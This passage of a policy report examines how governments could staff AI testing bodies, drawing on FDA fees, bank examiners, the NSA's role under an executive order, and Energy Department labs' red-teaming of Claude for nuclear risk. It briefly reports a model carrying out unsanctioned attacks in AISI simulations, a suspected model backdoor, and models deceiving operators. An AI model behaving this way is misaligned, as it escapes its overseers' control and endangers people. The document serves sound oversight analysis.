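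The Congressional Research Service (1997) found that the FDA had needed one-third less time to review and approve new drugs since 1993, while the number it approved had risen by one-third. But the fees don't explain all of the speedup, because approval times were already falling. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that applications submitted in 1987 took 33 months on average to win approval, compared with 19 months for those submitted in 1992. The FDA probably reviewed many of the 1992 applications after the fees began, so the fees may explain part of that drop.

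GAO also found that companies with more experience of the process tended to get quicker decisions. It had doubts about how the FDA measured its progress. *FDA User Fees* recommended measuring review time from the date a company first submitted an application, even if the FDA then sent it back as incomplete. Otherwise the agency could look faster without getting drugs to patients any sooner. Congress renewed the law in 1997 without requiring this measure.

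The main dispute is whether the FDA can be strict with companies that pay its reviewers' salaries. The law sets deadlines for decisions but doesn't require the FDA to approve anything, and a company pays the same fee even if the agency rejects its drug. The fees put indirect pressure on the FDA because Congress has to renew them every five years, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry beforehand. If the fees lapsed, the FDA could lose many of its reviewers.

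Critics looked for evidence of harm in the number of drugs that companies later had to withdraw. In 2002 an industry spokesman replied that between 2% and 3% of drugs approved in the 1980s and 1990s had been recalled for safety reasons, both before and after the law, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace*. This is weak reassurance, because a ten-year average can hide a recent rise, and a harmful drug may stay on sale for years before anyone notices. The FDA still grew more dependent on fees, which were due to bring in about $1.2 billion over the next five years, up from $700 million over the previous five, and which now pay for most of its work on human drugs.

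In March 2025 the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA. It said drug reviewers and inspectors would be exempt. Even if the department kept to this, the cuts could still affect reviewers, because they depend on colleagues who write guidance, manage records and negotiate with companies.

### Banks: years of training before an examiner takes charge

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which was founded in 1863 and supervises national banks, mostly trains its own examiners. New recruits spend six to eight months on a training team that takes part in real bank examinations, according to an archived OCC careers page. After several years of further training, they take a test to become commissioned National Bank Examiners, who can run an entire examination. The OCC also hires experienced bankers for more senior posts but may require them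 to pass the same test.

To earn a commission at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, examiners have to complete courses, work on examinations and temporarily act as the examiner in charge, according to the Federal Reserve OIG (2024). An AI testing body could similarly let evaluators sign off on a result only after they have led a test under supervision.

Bank regulators can also offer better pay than most federal agencies. A 1989 law let the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, set salaries outside the General Schedule. It directed the agencies to keep their pay and benefits comparable so that they would not hire away one another's staff. Banks cover the cost through regular OCC assessments, based mainly on bank size, and FDIC deposit insurance premiums, so neither agency depends on Congress for its annual budget.

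At the largest banks, examiners work inside the bank or on a team that follows it all year. Like inspectors at nuclear plants, they may grow too close to the people they oversee. The OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have policies to rotate the managers who oversee large banks every five years, but the FDIC does not require it, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Banking Dive reported that examiners at two banks told GAO that FDIC managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them.

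Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who has overseen a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in government cannot take a paid job there for a year after leaving, but can join a competitor straight away. Congress passed the law after the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank went to work for the bank. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC did not systematically track where its departing staff were going, which made it harder to decide whose past work needed checking.

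### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank had many of these safeguards around it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised the bank with experienced examiners, who had legal access to its records. Its assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, in its account of its own supervision, sets out what examiners did and when:

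| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 to mid-2021 | Examiners rate the bank's parent company "satisfactory" every year |
| February 2021 | The company passes $100 billion in assets and moves to a stricter supervision programme |
| November 2021 | A new team reports weak management of liquidity, the ability to pay depositors who want their money back |
| Late 2021 | The team considers a downgrade, but officials decide it does not yet have enough evidence |
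| May 2022 | Examiners find serious weaknesses in the board, internal audit and risk management |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank and plan an informal enforcement agreement |
| December 2022 | Examiners warn senior officials that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion so far that year |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails with 31 supervisory findings still open and the agreement still in draft |

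Examiners noticed the growing risks but did not fully appreciate the danger of the bank's concentrated deposits and bond holdings. Their 2021 liquidity examination looked at how the bank managed its liquidity, separately from how much it had. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by checking that a developer has a good testing procedure without testing the model.

Staffing was part of the problem. Between 2016 and 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%. Until 2021 the bank's examiners generally came from a group that worked on smaller banks, and they spent fewer hours on it as it grew. The San Francisco office planned a team of 20 for the stricter programme but had only 15 people at the end of 2022.

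More examiners might have found the problems sooner, but they would still have had to persuade the Federal Reserve to act. Staff told its reviewers that they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They also hesitated to overturn a "satisfactory" rating that colleagues had given months earlier.

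Later reviews disagree about the cause. The Federal Reserve (2023) called for a culture in which supervisors can act despite uncertainty, for example by making a bank hold more capital until it fixes its controls. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, put more weight on a supervisory approach that had not kept up with the bank's growth. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) said that if the watchdog was right, weakening banks' procedural protections would be a mistake. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had been distracted from basic financial risks and behaved more like management consultants.

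Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later ordered a new review from a consulting firm. It also found that examiners were slow to act, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Bowman blames a system of committees in which nobody was clearly responsible. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned the firm's independence because of its apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the Federal Reserve loosened its rules in 2019. The reviewers agree that supervisors were too slow, but their explanations support different reforms.

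Bowman's reforms include a plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision division in Washington from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through departures and retirements, according to Finance News Network's *Federal Reserve to Shrink Supervision Division*. In October 2026 Bowman announced five supervisory regions, each with one accountable leader, to replace a structure based on the 12 regional Reserve Banks.

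Clearer responsibility might have helped in 2021, but examiners also need to know that their managers will support them. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that some examiners were sidelined or taken off the job after banks complained to Bowman. If their colleagues conclude that tough findings will damage their careers, they may raise the next warning even later.

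### What an AI testing body could copy

Industry fees could give an AI testing body a steadier income than annual appropriations. If six developers split equally the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress estimated for CAISSI's full workload, each would pay $14 million. But losing one developer would remove a sixth of the budget, whereas the OCC spreads its costs over hundreds of banks. A compulsory annual levy would be safer than a charge for each test, because a developer could not reduce the body's income by submitting fewer models. The levy should also not depend on whether the testing body meets deadlines, or the body would face the same pressure to hurry as the NRC.

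Special pay would help with recruitment, though even the bank regulators' salaries are far below what top AI researchers earn. The NRC's unused powers show that, besides permission to pay more, managers need to know which skills their staff lack and have money set aside to pay for them.

An internal qualification would make recruits' backgrounds matter less. A former AI developer employee, a statistician and a security officer could all take the same practical exam, and each would have to show the skills their previous job had not taught. The testing body could also answer critics who say it relies on a few former developer employees by pointing to the public standard its evaluators have to meet.

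Legal access to companies helps regulators train their staff as well as enforce rules. Nuclear inspectors learn a plant by walking around it every day, and bank examiners can compare confidential records from several banks. An evaluator based at an AI developer could follow training runs, read internal incident reports and hear employees' concerns. This would be one of the few ways to learn how developers train frontier models without having worked for one. Evaluators would need a time limit at each developer and a ban on joining it soon afterwards.

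### Why AI is a harder case

Nuclear, drug and bank regulators had more time to learn. A reactor can run for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of one design stays useful for years. Each new drug is different, but reviewers judge most of them with clinical trials, whose basic methods change slowly. In AI, AISI found that open models can match the cyber abilities of frontier models within months. Training a bank examiner takes so long that someone who started in 2023, when AISI opened, might still not be commissioned.

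An AI qualification would therefore have to be shorter, with more frequent retraining. Some skills should last, such as designing a fair test, calculating uncertainty and reading transcripts carefully. Knowledge of particular models and elicitation techniques will go out of date much sooner, so evaluators would need to requalify in those areas, perhaps every year. Silicon Valley Bank is the closest parallel because it changed faster than its supervisors reviewed it. The supervisors did not issue their ratings for 2021 until August 2022, and several generations of AI models could be released during a delay that long.

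The older regulators could also recruit from existing professions. The FDA could hire doctors and statisticians, bank regulators could hire accountants and bankers, and the NRC could hire people who had run reactors for the Navy. No university degree or military service yet provides comparable training in evaluating frontier models, and the largest group of people with relevant experience works for the developers.

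Governments helped create the nuclear profession. The Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission trained reactor specialists for about two decades before the NRC opened, and many of them later worked in private industry. A government could do the same for AI evaluation by funding degrees, apprenticeships and public computing for trainees to practice on. The first graduates would arrive too late to test the models developers are training now, so a testing body that started today would have to borrow or hire experienced people while it trained their replacements.

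## Using security agencies: the NSA and GCHQ

Security agencies already employ people who hold clearances, work on secure networks and can attack and defend computer systems, so a government can assign them to AI work without waiting for recruits to qualify. In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, the deciding role in judging AI models' hacking abilities. Britain has kept its testing in a civilian body, AISI, which draws on people from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart.

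### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the federal cyber-defence agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they also had to develop a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models.

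Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order rules out using the framework to create a licence or approval requirement.

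An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Thirty days is still far longer than AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Who sets the threshold and who decides

The order's wording leaves the NSA director's role partly unclear. Three agencies build the measuring process, but the director makes "such a determination" and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* takes it to mean the decision on each model, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier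 AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. On either reading, the other officials can advise the director but can't overrule the decision.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. NIST has only a consulting role, although CAISI, which is part of NIST, already had testing agreements with developers. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

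The NSA can apply the label without a developer's consent, although developers can refuse to hand over a model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that the NSA bases the label on a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. The agency would have little to test if a developer withheld an unreleased model, so the label matters most for models that are already in use or that a developer has agreed to share.

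### What existed by the end of 2026

On 3 August the White House said it had finished its AI framework on time but would not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The next day, officials met technology companies to go through the framework. It exempts open-weight models, according to three unnamed sources in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption includes Chinese models, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). This leaves a large gap, because open models trail the frontier by only months on cyber tasks. An ability that the NSA reviews in a closed model could soon appear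 in an open one that the programme does not cover. The NSA could still download and test the open model, but only after its public release.

On 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that there were many conversations with developers. His remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational or that any company had supplied a model through it, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

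Better evidence came in early September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". But Altman also mentioned working with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", so it is unclear how much of the review the NSA did. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

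Some members of Congress want to make the reviews compulsory. In November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA their most capable models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Gottheimer argued that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

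The White House has meanwhile encouraged companies to arrange their own checks. In December, it met the signatories of a separate voluntary accord, who agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### The British arrangement

The National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's public-facing arm, works with AISI and advises British organisations on defending themselves. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ. AISI also has national security leaders on its advisory board and people from the national security community in its policy and operations teams. But AISI is part of the science department, and no intelligence chief has the final say on its findings.

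| | United States, under the order | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The NSA director makes the formal determination | AISI, a civilian institute |
| Security agency's role | Helps to build the benchmark and decides | Supplies some leaders and works with AISI |
| Subjects | Cyber abilities | Cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, influence on people and other subjects |
| Publication | Classified benchmark, with no duty to publish results | AISI publishes many of its findings |
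| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

AISI can use GCHQ's experience and contacts while publishing research and employing scientists who would not work for an intelligence agency. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, so it does not need a security agency's computers for most of its work. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much GCHQ's specialists contribute to particular tests.

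### What security staff can and cannot test

Horizon says the NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber specialists. Its director also leads US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and oversees the security of classified networks. The agency's specialists can build realistic simulated networks, judge whether a vulnerability is new and serious, and compare a model's methods with those of foreign attackers. They are also well placed to carry out forensic investigations of incidents.

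The NSA has some experience with AI models. Its AI Security Center has worked with CAISSI on evaluations, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June requires it to help companies secure their models and data centres, which could include joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. The agency has also used versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Staff who do this every day will learn a lot about eliciting models' cyber capabilities.

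Security specialists are less likely to know how developers train AI models or why a model behaves as it does. When GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations, a security specialist could have traced each step. Explaining why the model attacked is an alignment question and may require people who have studied or run the training.

The order does not assign such questions to the NSA. It focuses on hacking and critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this focus as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety to security. AISI, by contrast, studies how AI could manipulate people or reduce their autonomy. A foreign intelligence agency is poorly suited to that work because it lacks social scientists with the right background and many citizens would object to it studying how they can be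 influenced. Gottheimer's bill would add chemical, biological and radiological weapons to the reviews, and the NSA would need scientists from other agencies to assess them.

The cost is uncertain because the order provides no new money and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, leaves the resources for benchmarking unclear. Using existing NSA staff requires no new salaries, but it takes them away from other work while they test models.

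Security agency staff do not depend on developers for their salaries, but their agencies have their own interests in the models. The NSA wants to use them, and parts of it temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute with Anthropic. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may also value a hacking ability that a civilian tester would want the developer to restrict. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and is fighting the company in court, so Anthropic might reasonably doubt that the NSA will treat its models the same as a rival's.

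### Clearances and citizenship

This route is fast only if the agency uses people who already work there. New NSA recruits generally need a full clearance, often with a polygraph test, which can take a year or more, according to Horizon. An engineer who applied on the day Trump signed the order could easily still have been waiting in December. Some jobs at CAISI and the Energy Department involve only unclassified work and don't have this delay.

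Many foreign nationals cannot get an American security clearance at all, so AISI can recruit researchers whom an American security agency would have to turn away.

A government can avoid part of this problem by having uncleared scientists develop methods on unclassified tasks and cleared staff apply them to secret ones. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI's agreements with developers already allow classified testing and let evaluators from other agencies take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

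Clearance rules also limit what testers can discuss with developers. If the test tasks are classified, an NSA evaluator may be unable to tell an uncleared engineer which task the model failed, so the engineer can't suggest a better way to run the model. The NSA could then underestimate the model's capabilities without realizing it.

### The argument over secrecy

Outsiders cannot check a classified result. An academic statistician can't see whether the benchmark includes enough tasks, and other testing teams can't reuse the tasks or learn from the NSA's mistakes. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that Congress is not guaranteed an unclassified summary, GAO has no role, and freedom of information requests provide no access. The administration also stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments that June, so the public has no official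 American assessments to use instead.

Some secrecy is justified. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A realistic test might also contain a working attack on a power grid, and future models could learn the answers if the tasks became public.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a broader defence of secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the framework is mainly useful for giving the government an early look at new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it makes the programme sound more like intelligence gathering than product testing. An early look helps the government prepare, but it is much less useful to a hospital or bank deciding whether to use the model.

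The reasons for hiding the test tasks do not apply to the whole framework. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the US government has for decades published export control limits, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants officials to state which kinds of capability trigger a review and to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Under this proposal, developers would also get written reasons and a right of appeal.

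Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. A threshold would need frequent revision whether it was public or secret. AISI's reports on its simulated networks also suggest that a government can say how far a model got in an attack without explaining how to repeat it.

### Outside assessors for the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the expertise to catch errors. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models through, and a badly designed test could miss them without anyone noticing.

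The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as independent assessors. It names centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres already have secure facilities, staff experienced in AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the department. Their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

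This would give the NSA a second opinion from people with no financial stake in whether a model gets the label. But the centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. They already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark. Their contracts also come from the department that includes the NSA, so an assessor who criticised the NSA's tests would be criticising part of an important customer.

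The federation accepts that another step would take time and money. Examining each model would use up some of the 30 days, but the centres could avoid this by checking the benchmark between releases, using older models whose abilities are well known. Their findings would probably stay classified, but the government could publish how often they disagreed with the NSA and whether it changed its tests as a result.

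## Using the Energy Department's national laboratories

The US Energy Department's national laboratories employ the scientists who design and maintain American nuclear weapons, so they can test AI models for dangers that most other evaluators lack the clearance to discuss. Since 2024 the department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk, and one of its laboratories has worked with OpenAI to study how AI helps novices do biology experiments. But the department also uses these companies' models and relies on the companies for free tools and computing, which weakens its independence as a tester.

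### Government laboratories with private employers

The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, but contractors run 16 of them and employ their staff. A contractor can be a university, a company or a partnership formed for the purpose. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, for example, and Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore. The department decides what work it wants, covers the costs and gives the contractor a yearly grade that affects its fee. The Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) grades Livermore's contractor on work including nuclear security training, cancer research and cybersecurity. The department could also add AI testing to a contractor's goals.

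Laboratory staff are not civil servants, so the ceiling on the main federal pay scale does not apply to them. The contractor sets salaries within rules that the department approves, and it can hire without going through the federal hiring process. Pay can be higher than in the civil service, but few laboratories could match what a leading AI researcher earns at a developer. The department also pays for overheads, so a year of a scientist's time costs it much more than the salary.

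In an emergency, the laboratories' main advantage is the staff they already have. The department can move a cleared scientist to a new project without hiring anyone. New recruits to classified work have to wait for a clearance, as they do at the NSA, and generally have to be US citizens. Most of the laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, so they can also lend staff to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

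Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, specialise in nuclear weapons. American law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. A university or private evaluator can test a model's answers about public nuclear science, but it lacks the secret knowledge needed to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

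The laboratories also have classified buildings, secure networks and some of the world's fastest computers. Hoagland, an official at the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Livermore's El Capitan can perform 2.79 quintillion calculations per second at its peak. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Running a model on a government machine could let evaluators ask secret questions without sending them to the developer, though it would not automatically let them inspect the model's weights.

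### Testing Claude for nuclear risk

The NNSA, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone misuse nuclear technology. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later added the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it tested only for nuclear risks.

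After a year of red-teaming, the two sides began building a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and described how they had divided the work:

| Stage | NNSA | Anthropic |
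|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Probed Claude for a year | Supplied the models |
| Defining the risk | Wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with the company | – |
| Building the classifier | – | Turned the list into a working classifier |
| Writing the test | Gave example prompts | Generated hundreds of synthetic prompts from them |
| Checking the results | Confirmed whether the classifier's labels were right | Refined the classifier and repeated the test |
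| Using the classifier | – | Ran it on a share of Claude's traffic |

Anthropic credits the national laboratories as co-developers but does not say what each of them did. It found the technology less difficult than the limits on what each side could share, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Synthetic prompts solved both problems, and the test used more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

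The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8% (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). A test of 300 prompts would have had about 219 harmful prompts and only about 81 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

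With so few harmless prompts, zero false alarms is weak evidence. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 44% chance of flagging none of 81. That error rate would matter in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

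When Anthropic used the classifier on real conversations during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it wrongly flagged some that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

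The test was also not fully independent. Anthropic built the classifier, generated the test prompts and refined the system between rounds, while the NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic does not say whether it had already used the prompts behind the final scores to improve the classifier. The NNSA could have run a stronger test by keeping a set of prompts to itself, as NIST does with its hidden datasets.

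Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts the classifier serves much purpose. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to the institute. She argues that a model can draw only on its training data, so the classifier is unnecessary if Claude's data contained no nuclear secrets. But a model might still combine public facts in a way that helps a weapons builder. The NNSA is better placed than almost anyone to know whether Claude does this, but Anthropic's announcement includes no results from the year of red-teaming, so outsiders cannot tell whether Khlaaf is right.

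A political dispute later put the partnership at risk. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. It is unclear whether the NNSA kept testing Claude during the dispute. A testing programme that depends on a voluntary partnership can end when the two sides fall out, even if the model has become more dangerous.

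### Joint testing through TRAINS

The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) lets the laboratories, which know more about weapons than about eliciting AI models' capabilities, work with people whose strengths are the reverse. The American AI testing centre, now called CAISI, set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. The first members included ten national laboratories, the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

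TRAINS covers frontier models and a wider range of dangers than the NNSA's work with Anthropic, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Its members develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. A weapons scientist can judge whether an answer is dangerous while an evaluator from the testing centre tries to get the model's best performance. Regular exercises would also help the two groups learn each other's technical language before a crisis.

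The announcement gives the taskforce no budget or staff of its own. Members contribute their expertise and equipment, so a laboratory has to find time for TRAINS alongside its other work. The testing centre leads the taskforce but cannot order a laboratory to prioritise an AI test.

### Biology experiments at Los Alamos

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study of whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work. OpenAI said that a person may describe a technique correctly in writing and still fail to carry it out with real samples. It also wanted to study GPT-4o's ability to handle images and speech, because a user could show the model their equipment through a camera and ask what had gone wrong. According to Los Alamos, the original plan was to give experts safe tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones and measure how much the model improved their completion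 rate and accuracy.

A year later, Los Alamos described an experiment in which novices, guided by AI, learned to engineer *E. coli* to produce insulin and then purified it. OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos provided the biologists and helped design the experiment. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research budget.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) concludes that AI can improve novices' ability to carry out complex experiments, for good or harmful purposes. It does not report how many people took part, how many succeeded or how well a group without AI did. Without results from a comparison group, readers cannot tell how much of the novices' success was due to AI.

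This study tested a frontier developer's models, but it was narrow and slow. GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's most capable model by the time Los Alamos described the results. Studies like this are most useful for checking whether quicker tests, such as written questions about laboratory problems, predict what people can do in practice.

### Livermore's Mjölnir testbed

In April 2026, Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for models used in the energy sector. Utilities, equipment suppliers and researchers upload a model and run simulated attacks on it. The testbed measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, leak sensitive data or perform worse after an attack (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). Users can then compare models to see which resists attacks best and by how much (FedScoop,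 *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*).

Mjölnir is much narrower than frontier testing. It helps a utility decide whether a model is secure enough to use on the grid, but it is not designed to test whether the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic could help someone make a weapon. Users must also upload the model themselves, which they usually can't do if the developer keeps the weights private.

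The testbed could still help with incidents like the suspected backdoor in LawAI's hypothetical grid crisis, because Livermore's staff will have experience attacking models that run critical equipment and utilities will know whom to call.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

All of this testing has depended on cooperation from developers or other model owners. In September 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make testing compulsory and put the Energy Department in charge. It would apply to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. At the peak speed Hoagland gave, El Capitan would need about 415 days to do that many calculations, though it can work faster at the lower precision common in AI training.

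The bill would give the department far more access than evaluators usually get. On request, a developer would have to hand over a model's code, training data, weights, and details of its design and training. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to cooperate once they took steps to start a training run, so the department could ask questions long before the model was finished.

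However, the department could not block a model for doing badly in a test. The ban on release would apply only to developers that fail to take part or hand over information. A developer that cooperated fully would get a report on the risks and could then release the model anyway. Within 360 days, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing rules. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

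The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up the programme, which leaves little time to hire anyone. The bill does not mention the national laboratories or provide any money, but the department would almost certainly have to use laboratory staff to meet the deadline. Those staff would be well prepared to test for weapons risks and protect model weights, but less prepared for some of the bill's other subjects, such as harm to labour markets or models that deceive their operators.

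Congress has shown little sign of passing the bill. When the senators introduced it, the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). As of June 2026, the latest recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

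### The Genesis Mission and the department's independence

The Energy Department has become much more dependent on AI companies since the senators introduced their bill. In November 2025, Trump created the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years by combining AI with the laboratories' supercomputers, data and scientific equipment. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations the next month, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic is also a partner and said its role was to support research across all 17 laboratories.

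In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). OpenAI's share was $200 million, and Google and Anthropic promised $150 million each (CoinGape, *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*). By late November, the industry total had reached $2.5 billion.

Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact and made partnerships important. A Senate draft would provide at most about $467.8 million for the mission in fiscal year 2027. The companies have pledged more than five times that much, though the comparison is rough because some pledges cover several years and consist of the companies' own products.

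The laboratories are also customers of AI companies. Anthropic announced that Livermore has expanded its use of Claude, and OpenAI planned to give about 15,000 scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia access to its models. A laboratory could therefore have to report a serious danger in a model that its researchers use every day and that the developer provides partly for free.

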